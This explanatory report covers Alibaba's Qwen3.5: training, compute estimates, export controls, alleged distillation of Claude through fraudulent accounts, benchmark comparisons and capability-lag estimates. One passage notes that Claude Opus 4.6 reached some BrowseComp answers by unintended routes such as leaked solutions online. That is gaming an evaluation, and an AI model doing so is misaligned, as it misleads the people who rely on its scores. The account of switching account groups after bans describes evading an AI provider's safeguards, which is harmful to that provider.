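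The next stage was reinforcement learning, which Alibaba credits with most of the gains from post-training. The model attempts a task, such as repairing a faulty program, in a software environment. An automatic check, for instance the program's own tests, scores the attempt. Alibaba says it expanded "virtually all RL tasks and environments we could conceive" and made them harder and more varied, without aiming at particular benchmarks.

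Alibaba ran the attempts and the weight updates on separate machines because some attempts take far longer than others and would otherwise hold up the updates. But some attempts then come from a slightly outdated copy of the model. Alibaba says it limited how outdated these copies were, and that its engineering made the whole process three to five times faster.

Outside tests fit this account. Artificial Analysis attributed the improvement over Qwen3-235B mainly to agent tasks, the kind that such environments train. When the model should have admitted that it did not know, it still answered 88 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for its predecessor. But Alibaba has not disclosed how many environments it used or how much computing they took. Its table of models before post-training shows Qwen3.5 matching or beating Qwen3-235B on every test, so pre-training also contributed to the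 improvement.

### Estimating the computing

By a common rule, the first stage of training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token. Running the token through the model takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. Qwen3.5 has 17 billion active parameters, so it would take about 100 billion operations per token (6 × 17 billion).

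The number of tokens has to be a guess. The Kaitchup gives 36 trillion for Qwen3 and 15 trillion for Qwen3-Next, and Alibaba says it trained Qwen3.5 on significantly more text-and-image tokens than Qwen3. At an assumed 40 trillion, the total is about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5, which it labels speculative, is 6.6 × 10²⁵, or 16 times as much. Other assumptions change the comparison as follows:

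| Assumed training tokens | Estimated operations | GPT-5 estimate as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| 15 trillion, as for Qwen3-Next | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 43 |
| 36 trillion, as for Qwen3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 18 |
| 40 trillion | 4.1 × 10²⁴ | 16 |
| 90 trillion | 9.2 × 10²⁴ | 7 |

The estimate rises in direct proportion to the number of tokens. Qwen3.5 would have needed about 650 trillion tokens to match the GPT-5 figure, far more than "tens of trillions". So if Epoch AI's figure is roughly right, GPT-5 took several times as much computing as Qwen3.5, though the exact multiple is uncertain. Using all 397 billion parameters in the formula is a worse error, because it gives 9.5 × 10²⁵ and puts Qwen3.5 above GPT-5.

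The formula also leaves out the reinforcement learning, which may have taken a lot of computing. Neither figure covers the experiments and failed runs that come before a final training run. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI used less computing for GPT-5's final run than for the earlier GPT-4.5's, but probably used more for GPT-5's development as a whole, because the company's projected spending on computing for research grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

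Comparisons with Anthropic's models are even weaker. Epoch AI puts Claude 3 Opus at 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, about four times the estimate for Qwen3.5, and Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10²⁶. But Epoch inferred the Claude 3 Opus figure from benchmark scores, so using it to compare how much ability each company gets from its computing would be circular.

### Chips and export controls

The use of 8-bit arithmetic is only weak evidence of which chips trained Qwen3.5. Nvidia's chips have supported 8-bit floating-point numbers since the H100 generation, so the method is consistent with training on Nvidia hardware but does not prove it. More is known about which chips can run the finished model. Dell offers it for servers with Nvidia's H200, and SemiAnalysis cites instructions for running it on Huawei's Ascend chips, but neither fact identifies the chips Alibaba used for training.

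The main training run, at an estimated 4 × 10²⁴ operations, would have taken some 2.8 million hours of H100 time, or about two months on 2,000 chips. This assumes that each chip achieved around 40 per cent of its maximum of about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second, as is common in large training runs. A company of Alibaba's size could plausibly assemble that many chips despite American restrictions. A shortage would limit experiments, reinforcement learning and serving customers more than the main training run. Junyang Lin's complaint about delivery demands is consistent with this.

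It is harder to tell whether the controls shaped the design, because the commercial reason Alibaba gave, the cost to customers, is enough to explain it. Sparse experts, a small KV cache and 8-bit arithmetic all save computing, which would appeal to any company that pays for electricity as well as to one short of chips. Researchers at an American university and at Nvidia invented Gated DeltaNet, and OpenAI used a mixture of experts in its own open model, gpt-oss-120b. The design also uses more memory to save arithmetic, which is not an obvious choice for a company that has trouble buying the chips that supply both.

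### What distillation is

American companies and officials offer another explanation for how Chinese developers do so much with less computing. They say these developers train their models on the outputs of American models. In this practice, called distillation, developers send many prompts to a stronger model, the teacher, and record its responses. They then train a weaker model, the student, to reproduce those responses token by token.

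Developers who own the teacher can also copy the probability it assigned to every possible next token, which carries more information than the text alone. Outsiders usually get only the text. The most useful text contains the teacher's reasoning as well as its answer, because a student can learn the intermediate steps. Developers can also use a teacher to grade the student's work or write training tasks.

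Distillation is cheaper than discovering good solutions by trial and error, and it is not improper in itself. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) calls it "a widely used and legitimate training method" and notes that laboratories routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission.

### The accusations of 2026

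On 23 February, a week after the release of Qwen3.5, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic said this broke its terms of service and its ban on use from China. OpenAI made similar charges early in the year, and none of these first accusations named Alibaba.

The White House followed in April with a memo accusing China of "industrial-scale" campaigns, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported. The State Department then sent its posts abroad a cable accusing companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’*.

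Anthropic first publicly accused Alibaba in June, after Reuters saw a letter Anthropic had sent to American senators. According to *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026), Anthropic alleged that operators linked to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had generated 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Anthropic called it the largest known attack of its kind on the company, AsiaOne reported in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026).

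In September Anthropic gave a higher count in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026), attributing more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, far more than to any other company it named. Anthropic said Alibaba had collected the written reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and used it to distil Claude's abilities into "Qwen 3.5, 3.6, and 3.7". It also said Alibaba had used Claude to help build its reinforcement-learning environments and to advance its research on model design.

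The dates make this charge difficult to apply to the model released in February. Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on 16 February, so that model cannot have been trained on anything Alibaba collected between May and July. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 only in early February. "Qwen 3.5" may refer to later members of the family or later versions of the hosted model, but Anthropic did not specify. Anthropic can see the requests in its own logs, but what Alibaba did with the responses is harder to observe, and Anthropic did not explain how it traced them into particular Qwen models.

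One accusation of distillation covers the period shortly before Qwen3.5 appeared. On 8 September three American security agencies issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). They wrote that Alibaba had distilled several Claude models and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve its models' software engineering and customer-service dialogue, among other things. They gave the details of Alibaba's case in one sentence, without stating the number of exchanges or mentioning Qwen3.5.

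The agencies' dates for DeepSeek are also unreliable. They list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the mistake is a reason for caution about which outputs went into which model.

### The replies

Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, covered the June letter in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quoted Tian Feng, a former head of the Chinese AI company SenseTime's research institute, who said the whole industry uses distillation and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". China's commerce ministry responded that the American government's charges had no basis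 in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026).

Tian's point about common practice doesn't answer the charge of fraudulent accounts. Huxiu's *中国大模型创始人在政治上很愚蠢* ("The founders of China's AI companies are politically stupid", 2026) made a more careful criticism. It argued that Anthropic had used the label "distillation attack" for three different things: breaking the terms of an API contract, creating fake accounts, and secretly forwarding users' requests to Claude. Anthropic made the third charge against Moonshot and DeepSeek but not against Alibaba. The commentary also argued that Anthropic wanted to turn a commercial dispute into a national security issue and get Congress to outlaw training on a model's outputs.

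The same commentary blamed the Chinese companies for handing evidence to their opponents. It contrasted them with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, which it said had banned distillation after its own experience with Washington. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai also focused on the politics, describing how the United States had carried the issue from domestic policy into diplomacy.

American law does not clearly treat unauthorised distillation as theft. Fortune (2026) noted in June that existing export controls do not cover the practice at scale. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the matter. An expert on stock market listings told the magazine that the affair could strengthen the company's case to investors by presenting it as strategically important. In February, Fortune (2026) had mentioned Anthropic's complaint alongside the $1.5 billion the company agreed to pay authors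 who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries to train its models. That settlement affects Anthropic's standing to complain but is not evidence of whether Alibaba did what Anthropic alleges.

### How much distillation explains

Opinions differ widely on how much distillation helped, and none of the accusers has estimated how much worse Qwen3.5 or any other Chinese model would be without it. The three agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' development work, which they infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Anthropic says its research found that distillation can bring significant gains in coding, reasoning and agent tasks with fewer exchanges than these companies collected.

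The agencies refer to billions of tokens taken by six companies. Even if the 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba averaged 2,000 tokens each, they would total 0.3 trillion tokens, less than 1 per cent of an assumed 40 trillion training tokens. Distillation on this scale cannot replace the first stage of training, from which a model gets most of its general knowledge. Any effect would more likely be in post-training, where developers teach a model to reason at length and use tools, because the exchanges would be a very large dataset for that stage.

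Artificial Analysis found that Qwen3.5 improved most on agent tasks. Alibaba's explanation is more reinforcement learning, and the agencies' is copied skills. Either would produce much the same pattern of scores, and both may be true. Only Alibaba's training records could distinguish between them. The model's speed comes largely from its design, which distillation does not explain, because an outsider cannot copy a closed model's internal design from its answers.

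Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that abilities built on distillation may not last, because American companies will get better at detecting and blocking it. If he is right, Chinese models should fall further behind as the defences improve. By the summer, these defences had not yet stopped Alibaba, according to Anthropic, which said that when it banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group.

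## Benchmark results: Alibaba's own tests and outside tests

Alibaba published Qwen3.5's scores on 84 benchmarks, 40 for language and 44 for vision, alongside those of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Most commentators quoted only a few of these results. Across the full set, Qwen3.5 seldom came first in language, but it led half of the vision tests for which all three American models have scores.

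### Language, reasoning and agent tests

Qwen3.5 beat all three American models in 5 of the 40 language rows and trailed all three in 11. In the other 24 it beat one or two of them. The table below lists the five wins first, then seven rows in which at least one American model did better. All scores are out of 100.

| Test | What it asks of a model | Qwen3.5 | GPT-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
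| IFBench | Obey exact, unfamiliar rules about the form of an answer | 76.5 | 75.4 | 58.0 | 70.4 |
| MultiChallenge | Keep to earlier instructions and facts over a long conversation | 67.6 | 57.9 | 54.2 | 64.2 |
| NOVA-63 | Answer exam questions in many languages | 59.1 | 54.6 | 56.7 | 56.7 |
| BrowseComp | Find obscure facts on the web | 69.0 or 78.6 | 65.8 | 67.8 | 59.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Answer expert questions in many fields, with search and code | 48.3 | 45.5 | 43.4 | 45.8 |
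| τ²-Bench | Resolve a simulated customer's problem with a company's tools and rules | 86.7 | 87.1 | 91.6 | 85.4 |
| GPQA | Answer graduate-level science questions | 88.4 | 92.4 | 87.0 | 91.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repair real faults in open-source software | 76.4 | 80.0 | 80.9 | 76.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | Solve programming-contest problems | 83.6 | 87.7 | 84.8 | 90.7 |
| AA-LCR | Answer questions that draw on several long documents | 68.7 | 72.7 | 74.0 | 70.7 |
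| Terminal-Bench 2 | Complete computer tasks by typing commands | 52.5 | 54.0 | 59.3 | 54.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer the same expert questions without tools | 28.7 | 35.5 | 30.8 | 37.5 |

If four equally good models took 40 tests, each would come first about ten times and last about ten times by chance. Qwen3.5 came first about five times and last about ten. By Alibaba's own figures, it lost to each rival more often than it won, beating GPT-5.2 on 15 tests, Opus 4.5 on 13 and Gemini 3 Pro on 17.

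Many of Qwen3.5's losses are tiny. On the November round of HMMT, a student mathematics contest, it scored 92.7 and two of its rivals scored 93.3, a difference of less than one problem in a set of 30. Opus 4.5's lead on SWE-bench Verified comes to about 22 of 500 tasks, and the 6.8-point gap on Terminal-Bench 2 is about six of 89 tasks. But on Humanity's Last Exam, which has some 2,500 questions, Qwen3.5 trailed Gemini 3 Pro by 8.8 points, which is far too large a gap to be chance.

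On that exam, Qwen3.5 scored lowest of the four without tools and highest with them. Search and code added 19.6 points to its score, compared with 8 to 13 points for the American models. This suggests that the weakness is in factual recall, since a model that has learned fewer facts can gain more from looking them up. Part of the difference may also come from the search software that Alibaba built around its own model.

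Some early readings of the table were too generous to Qwen3.5. The Decoder credited it with top scores in "multilingualism", but it leads only one of the eight multilingual rows, NOVA-63, and trails all three American models in three others. The Hugging Face article was also wrong that Qwen3.5 beat the reasoning version of Qwen3-Max in every area, because the older Alibaba model scored higher in all five "Reasoning" rows, which cover contest mathematics and programming.

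### Vision tests

Qwen3.5 did much better on vision tests. It came first in 17 of the 34 vision rows that have scores for all the American models, and last in one. The other ten vision rows lack a score for at least one American model.

DeepLearning.AI's news item on the release reported 28 wins in 44, but the table supports at most 24, and that includes seven incomplete rows where no American score is above Qwen3.5's. Four of those seven rows have no American score at all.

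Gemini 3 Pro was the only close competitor overall. Qwen3.5 beat it in 19 of the complete rows, lost in 14 and tied in one. Opus 4.5 beat Qwen3.5 in only one complete row, MMVU, a benchmark of expert-level questions about videos.

Qwen3.5's best results came in three kinds of task:

- **Mathematics with diagrams:** on MathVision, which uses contest problems, it scored 88.6, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 86.6.
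- **Reading text in images:** on OCRBench it scored 93.1 to Gemini's 90.4.
- **Finding small details in large photographs:** on V* it scored 95.8 to Gemini's 88.0.

Qwen3.5 was weaker on video, leading in only one of seven comparisons, on MLVU, a test on long videos. It also trailed on MMMU, a test of university-level questions with figures and charts, scoring 85.0 to Gemini's 87.2.

The rows closest to office work are among those with missing scores. On OSWorld-Verified, where a model operates a desktop computer by looking at the screen, Qwen3.5 scored 62.2, Opus 4.5 66.3 and GPT-5.2 38.2. On ScreenSpot Pro, which asks a model to locate the right button in professional software, Gemini led by seven points. Qwen3.5's many wins in vision are therefore mostly on questions about a picture, and the evidence on using a computer by sight is thinner and less favourable.

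### How test settings move the scores

Alibaba disclosed several of its settings in footnotes, and some of them decide who comes first.

BrowseComp is the clearest case of a score that depends on the test setup. A search agent fills its context window with web pages, and the surrounding software must decide what to remove. In Alibaba's first setup, the software removed the oldest tool results once their total length passed a threshold, and Qwen3.5 scored 69.0. In the second, which Alibaba calls "discard-all", the software cleared the tool history and let the model continue with a fresh context, and it scored 78.6. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI had used the same strategy for their models. The 9.6-point difference is three times Qwen3.5's lead over GPT-5.2 in the first setup. Alibaba does not state how the American models managed old material, so it is unclear which of the two scores should be compared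 with theirs.

*Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such choices on smaller Qwen3.5 models, using BrowseComp-Plus, a version of the test with a fixed collection of documents. The researchers' software kept the five most recent search results and replaced older ones with a placeholder. With the best search engine, this raised the score of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a 35-billion-parameter model, from 62.9 to 74.6 per cent. The model made 53.5 more tool calls per question, because removing old pages left room for more searching.

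But the gain depended on the model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gained nothing from masking on the same test and lost 4.8 points on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants. Zhang and colleagues concluded that masking helps most when a model cannot yet filter out irrelevant pages by itself. Applying the same rule to every model would therefore not guarantee a fair comparison either.

On BabyVision, which tests basic visual skills that small children have, Qwen3.5's rank depends on whether it can write and run code, for instance to crop or enlarge an image. It scored 52.3 with code and 43.3 without, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 49.7. If the score without code is used, Qwen3.5 loses first place on BabyVision and its total of vision wins drops from 17 to 16. On V*, it leads either way, scoring 91.1 without code.

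Some of Alibaba's testing choices did not favour Qwen3.5. On MathVision, it ran Qwen3.5 with one fixed prompt but gave each rival the better of two runs. It also published and reported scores on HLE-Verified, a corrected edition of Humanity's Last Exam. All four models did better on the corrected questions, but Gemini's lead over Qwen3.5 grew from 8.8 to 10.4 points. For translation, Alibaba chose a harder subset of the WMT24++ test, so those scores are hard to compare with anyone else's.

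On the whole, Alibaba does not seem to have understated its American competitors' scores. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* gives the same scores as Alibaba for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on SWE-bench Verified, GPQA and the tool-assisted version of Humanity's Last Exam. On Terminal-Bench 2, Google lists Gemini 3 Pro at 56.9, while Alibaba lists it at 54.2.

The same page shows how much a score can depend on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and returns the results of its commands. GPT-5.2 scored 54.0 on Terminal-Bench 2 with a standard harness, Terminus-2, and 62.2 with OpenAI's own, Codex. Alibaba used the lower figure, which leaves Qwen3.5 only 1.5 points behind. For a customer who uses GPT-5.2 through Codex, the gap would be closer to ten points, though a harness designed for Qwen3.5 might raise its score too.

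### The Artificial Analysis index

Artificial Analysis, which has no model of its own to sell, tested the models under the same conditions and ranked Qwen3.5 third among open models. Qwen3.5 scored 45 on the firm's Intelligence Index, compared with 50 for GLM-5, 47 for Kimi K2.5 and 29 for Qwen3-235B.

The index then combined ten tests, including some from Alibaba's table, such as IFBench, Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA Diamond, the hardest portion of GPQA, and some that were not in the table, such as CritPt, which tests research-level physics. Most of these tests are public, so the index does not settle whether Alibaba had tuned the model to known benchmarks, as Nathan Lambert suspected. The outside runs do rule out favourable settings as the only reason for Alibaba's high scores, because Qwen3.5 also improved on its predecessor in those runs, by 28 points on IFBench and 12 on Humanity's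 Last Exam.

GDPval-AA is the most useful component for judging office work. Models produce presentations, analyses and similar documents, and the test compares these in pairs to give each model an Elo rating, as in chess. Qwen3.5 scored 1,221 and Qwen3-235B scored 860. On the usual Elo scale, a 361-point lead means the newer model would win about 89 per cent of comparisons between the two.

The American models were further ahead still. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks to harder business tests*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, reported ratings of 1,428 for GPT-5.2 and 1,399 for Opus 4.5. GPT-5.2 would beat Qwen3.5 about 77 per cent of the time. Anthropic's announcement, *Claude Opus 4.6*, put that model about 144 points above GPT-5.2. Ratings shift as new models join, so adding gaps measured on different dates gives only a rough estimate. By that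 estimate, Qwen3.5 was about as far behind Opus 4.6 as it was ahead of its own predecessor.

Scores on the index are comparable only within one version. Artificial Analysis has since replaced easier tests with harder ones, which lowered Qwen3.5's score between February and the autumn even though its weights stayed the same. It scores 34 under version 4.1.1. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs Qwen3.5 397B A17B* lists it at 18 under version 4.3.2, against 51 for Claude Opus 5, which came out in July. Comparing Qwen3.5's earlier score of 45 with a newer model's score on a later version would therefore greatly overrate Qwen3.5.

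### Factual recall and hallucination

Much of Qwen3.5's poor reputation for factual accuracy comes from one test in the index. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out easy or ambiguous ones. Models get no search engine or other tools, and are instructed to answer only if they are confident, since no answer is better than a wrong one. Gemini 2.5 Flash marks each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. Artificial Analysis released only part of the question set, which makes the test harder to prepare for than most.

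Jackson and colleagues define the hallucination rate as follows:

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

Here i is the number of incorrect answers, p the number of partly correct answers and a the number of questions the model declined to answer. The rate is the share of incorrect answers among the questions the model did not get fully right.

The 88 per cent rate that Artificial Analysis measured for Qwen3.5 in February is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get fully right. The model answered about 1,800 of the 6,000 questions (30 per cent) correctly. Of the remaining 4,200, it answered about 3,700 wrongly and either declined or was partly right on about 500. It was therefore wrong on some 62 per cent of all the questions.

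The test's headline score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Qwen3.5 scores −32, compared with −48 for Qwen3-235B, −11 for Kimi K2.5 and −1 for GLM-5. Qwen3.5 improved on Qwen3-235B almost entirely because it answered more questions correctly.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results page has data from a few weeks later and allows a wider comparison. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

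| Model | Correct, % of all questions | Hallucination rate, % | Wrong, % of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 31 | 89 | 61 |
| GPT-5.2 | 44 | 80 | 45 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 34 | 65 | 42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56 | 91 | 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46 | 61 | 33 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46 | 60 | 32 |
| GLM-5 | 27 | 34 | 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55 | 50 | 22 |

High hallucination rates are clearly not limited to Chinese or open models. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was higher than Qwen3.5's, and GLM-5, which is both Chinese and open, had the lowest in the table. Gemini 3 Pro guessed just as readily as Qwen3.5, but its knowledge was far broader, so it had fewer occasions to guess. GLM-5 had less knowledge than Qwen3.5 but usually declined to answer when uncertain. Qwen3.5 had limited knowledge and tended to answer anyway.

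This matters less when a company has the model answer from its own documents or connects it to a search engine, because the model then relies less on what it remembers. Jackson and colleagues argue that memory still matters then, because a model has to understand a question's terms to search well, and one that misjudges its own knowledge may not search when it should. On these figures, Qwen3.5 would be a poor choice for an unassisted chatbot that answers legal or medical questions.

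### Epoch AI's results

The research group Epoch AI uses results from many benchmarks to estimate a single score for each model, called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It gave the hosted version, Qwen3.5-Plus, a score of 147, which placed it 13th of the 158 models tracked at the time. GLM-5 also scored 147, although it leads Qwen3.5 by five points on the Artificial Analysis index. Epoch AI also lists an open-weight Alibaba model dated 13 February, probably the downloadable Qwen3.5, at 148.

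On GPQA Diamond, Epoch measured a score of 85 per cent, compared with the 88.4 per cent Alibaba had reported. The test has only 198 questions, so the gap is about seven answers, and a model's score can vary by that much between runs. The entry that is probably the open-weight version scored 86 per cent. These results broadly confirm Alibaba's figure and give no evidence that the company inflated it. On OTIS Mock AIME, a practice set for an American mathematics contest, the hosted version solved 87 per cent of the problems and GLM-5 solved 80 per cent.

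Qwen3.5-Plus did worse on Epoch's factual test, SimpleQA Verified, scoring 25 per cent on short questions with a single right answer. Epoch AI's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* reports a score of 74 per cent for Google's model. An Alibaba open model from July 2025 had scored 40 per cent, even though Artificial Analysis found that recall had improved between the two generations. The two organisations' questions evidently test different knowledge, but Qwen3.5 was far behind Google on both sets.

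Its worst result came on Vending-Bench 2. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes this version of the benchmark, in which a model runs a simulated vending business for a year. The model orders stock, sets prices and bargains with suppliers, some of whom are dishonest. It must also deal with late deliveries and refund demands. A run takes many millions of tokens, so no model can keep the whole history in its context window. The score is the money left at the end of the year, averaged over five runs.

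Qwen3.5-Plus finished with $1, while GLM-5 finished with $4,432. Alibaba's model from the previous July had ended $11 in debt. The highest score on Epoch's list has since reached $16,843. Andon Labs, which created the test and publishes the results Epoch uses, estimates that a skilled human strategy could earn around $63,000.

This outcome is hard to reconcile with a score of 86.7 on τ²-Bench unless the length of the task explains the difference. A customer-service conversation in τ²-Bench lasts a few dozen steps and has a known goal, while Vending-Bench's simulated year requires a model to remember what it ordered, notice when a supplier has cheated it and recover from its own mistakes. The result also bears out the complaints about Vending-Bench that developers had posted in the first days. However, it comes from a single simulation, and a recurring error in handling one tool could ruin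 all five runs.

### Tests in research papers

Academic researchers used Qwen3.5 in their own experiments during 2026, often in its smaller sizes. Their results vary more than the two indexes do.

The most flattering result comes from *SPM-Bench* (2026), a test on scanning probe microscopy, which images a surface by moving an extremely fine tip across it. Qwen3.5-Plus scored 0.881 out of 1 on the benchmark's main measure, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 (0.863), Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.762) and Opus 4.5 (0.745). Among the Claude models tested, only the later Opus 4.7 scored higher, at 0.936. Alibaba could hardly have prepared for such a specialised test, so the result is some evidence that the model performs well beyond familiar benchmarks. But it is weak evidence about performance in other fields, and the hosted version's tools may have raised the score.

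*Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026), a paper on a rival agent, reran τ²-Bench on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and obtained a score of about 33, whereas Alibaba had reported 81.2. The 48-point gap is too large to be noise. The test is sensitive to its setup because a second language model plays the customer and the software must read the agent's tool calls correctly. For its flagship table, Alibaba also applied corrections proposed by Anthropic to the airline portion of the test for every model.

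The paper's researchers also had a stake in the result, because their own agent scored 79.8, just below Alibaba's figure and far above the score from their rerun. They printed both numbers and marked Alibaba's as the best in the row. The discrepancy concerns a model with less than a tenth of the flagship's parameters, so it does not refute the flagship's 86.7. But it does mean a buyer should not expect to reproduce Alibaba's agent scores without its exact setup.

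Differences in numerical precision also complicate comparisons between open models. *ToolTurns* (2026), a November test of long conversations with tools, included Qwen3.5-397B-A17B among five open-weight models. The researchers ran it in Alibaba's official 8-bit version, Google's Gemma 4 at 4 bits and Qwen3.6-27B at 16 bits, so the ranking partly compares compressed copies. The tool results came from stored responses or from a language model imitating the tools, and several of the paper's worked examples depend on this. An agent that does well with simulated tools may still struggle when a live service is slow or returns an error.

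### The American models missing from the table

The three American models in Alibaba's comparison were released in November and December 2025. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February, eleven days before Qwen3.5. Sonnet 4.6 followed on 17 February and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on 19 February. Alibaba could not have tested the two later models, and eleven days may have been too short to run Opus 4.6 on 84 benchmarks, but leaving out all three makes Qwen3.5 look stronger against its American competitors than it was that week.

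Google DeepMind published scores for all three on five tests that also appear in Alibaba's table:

| Test | Qwen3.5 | Best American score in Alibaba's table | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 28.7 | 37.5 | 40.0 | 33.2 | 44.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 48.3 | 45.8 | 53.1 | 49.0 | 51.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 88.4 | 92.4 | 91.3 | 89.9 | 94.3 |
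| SWE-bench Verified | 76.4 | 80.9 | 80.8 | 79.6 | 80.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 52.5 | 59.3 | 65.4 | 59.1 | 68.5 |

All three newer models beat Qwen3.5 in every row. Google chose these tests to present its own model, and its setups may differ from Alibaba's. For example, GPT-5.2 scores 34.5 on the first test in Google's table and 35.5 in Alibaba's. A difference that size would not change the order in most rows, but it could reverse Sonnet 4.6's narrow lead with tools.

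Qwen3.5 loses its lead on two of the five language benchmarks it had won, Humanity's Last Exam with tools and BrowseComp, when these models are included. On BrowseComp, Anthropic reported 83.7 per cent for Opus 4.6 working as a single agent, above the higher of Alibaba's two figures. Anthropic had lowered that score slightly after finding that the model had reached some answers by unintended routes, such as copies of the solutions on the web. Alibaba mentions no such check in its notes, and any model that searches the live internet may come across leaked answers.

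Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.6* that Anthropic said Sonnet 4.6, its mid-priced model, performed about as well as Opus 4.5 for three-fifths of the price. So one day after Alibaba offered a free model with scores near those of Opus 4.5, Anthropic was selling that level of performance as its second tier.

On Epoch's index, Qwen3.5-Plus scored six points below Gemini 3 Pro and ten below GPT-5.2, both of which Alibaba had included in its own tests. Epoch AI's *Claude Sonnet 4.6* lists Sonnet 4.6 at 153 points, level with Gemini 3 Pro, and Opus 4.6 at 156. *Gemini Takes the Lead*, another DeepLearning.AI news item, reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro immediately took first place on the Artificial Analysis index.

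"Near the frontier" was therefore a fair description of Qwen3.5 for reading documents and images, following detailed instructions and answering questions with a search engine. On those tasks it matched or beat American models that were two or three months old. It was a few points behind on software repair. It was far behind on recalling specialised facts, producing professional documents and running a long task without supervision, and Alibaba's table included few tests that would have shown this.

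## How many months Chinese and open models trail the US frontier

A capability lag is the time between a frontier model first reaching a level of ability and a trailing model matching it. Published estimates vary widely, even for a single model. At its release in April 2026, DeepSeek's V4 Pro was 2.2 months behind on one widely used index and about eight months behind in tests by a US government agency.

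Almost all of these estimates measure how long ago the US frontier was at the level of the best Chinese or open model on a given date. Estimating how long that model's developer will need to reach today's frontier requires a forecast.

Some estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, while others compare Chinese models with American ones. The two comparisons give similar results for 2026, when most of the best open models are Chinese, but not for earlier years, when Meta's Llama was among the leading open models.

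### Epoch AI's estimate for open models

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It measured ability with its Capabilities Index, the ECI, which rests on a statistical model from exam research called item response theory. Each AI model has a single level of ability, C, and each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, a. The expected score is:

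score = σ(a(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent, and the slope sets how fast the score rises with ability. Epoch AI fits the abilities, difficulties and slopes together and fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Epoch AI warns that a model's score can shift when new results for other models come in, because the scores are fitted jointly. OpenAI's o3 scored about 144 in Epoch AI's October 2025 table and 147.3 in its May 2026 table, though the model had not changed. Lags should therefore be calculated from scores in a single table.

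Epoch AI calculated the four months as follows:

1. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the open-weight model with the highest ECI up to that date.
2. It resampled the benchmark scores at random and refitted the index many times, which gives every model a spread of possible scores.
3. It compared the open model with each past frontier model inside each refit. If the open model came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the refits, Epoch AI treated it as having plausibly caught up.
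4. It found the most recent date on which the frontier model was one that the open model had caught up with, and counted the days since.
5. It averaged the result over all the days.

The third step favors open models, because one can score below the closed model in 19 of 20 refits and still count as level. When Epoch AI required the open model's best estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag rose to six months. Four months is therefore close to the shortest lag consistent with the data, and six is nearer to a best guess.

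The gap in points supports the longer figure. Open models were 8 points behind on average (90 per cent confidence interval: 7 to 11), about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. Epoch AI also found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI's first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, 8 points is about seven months of progress.

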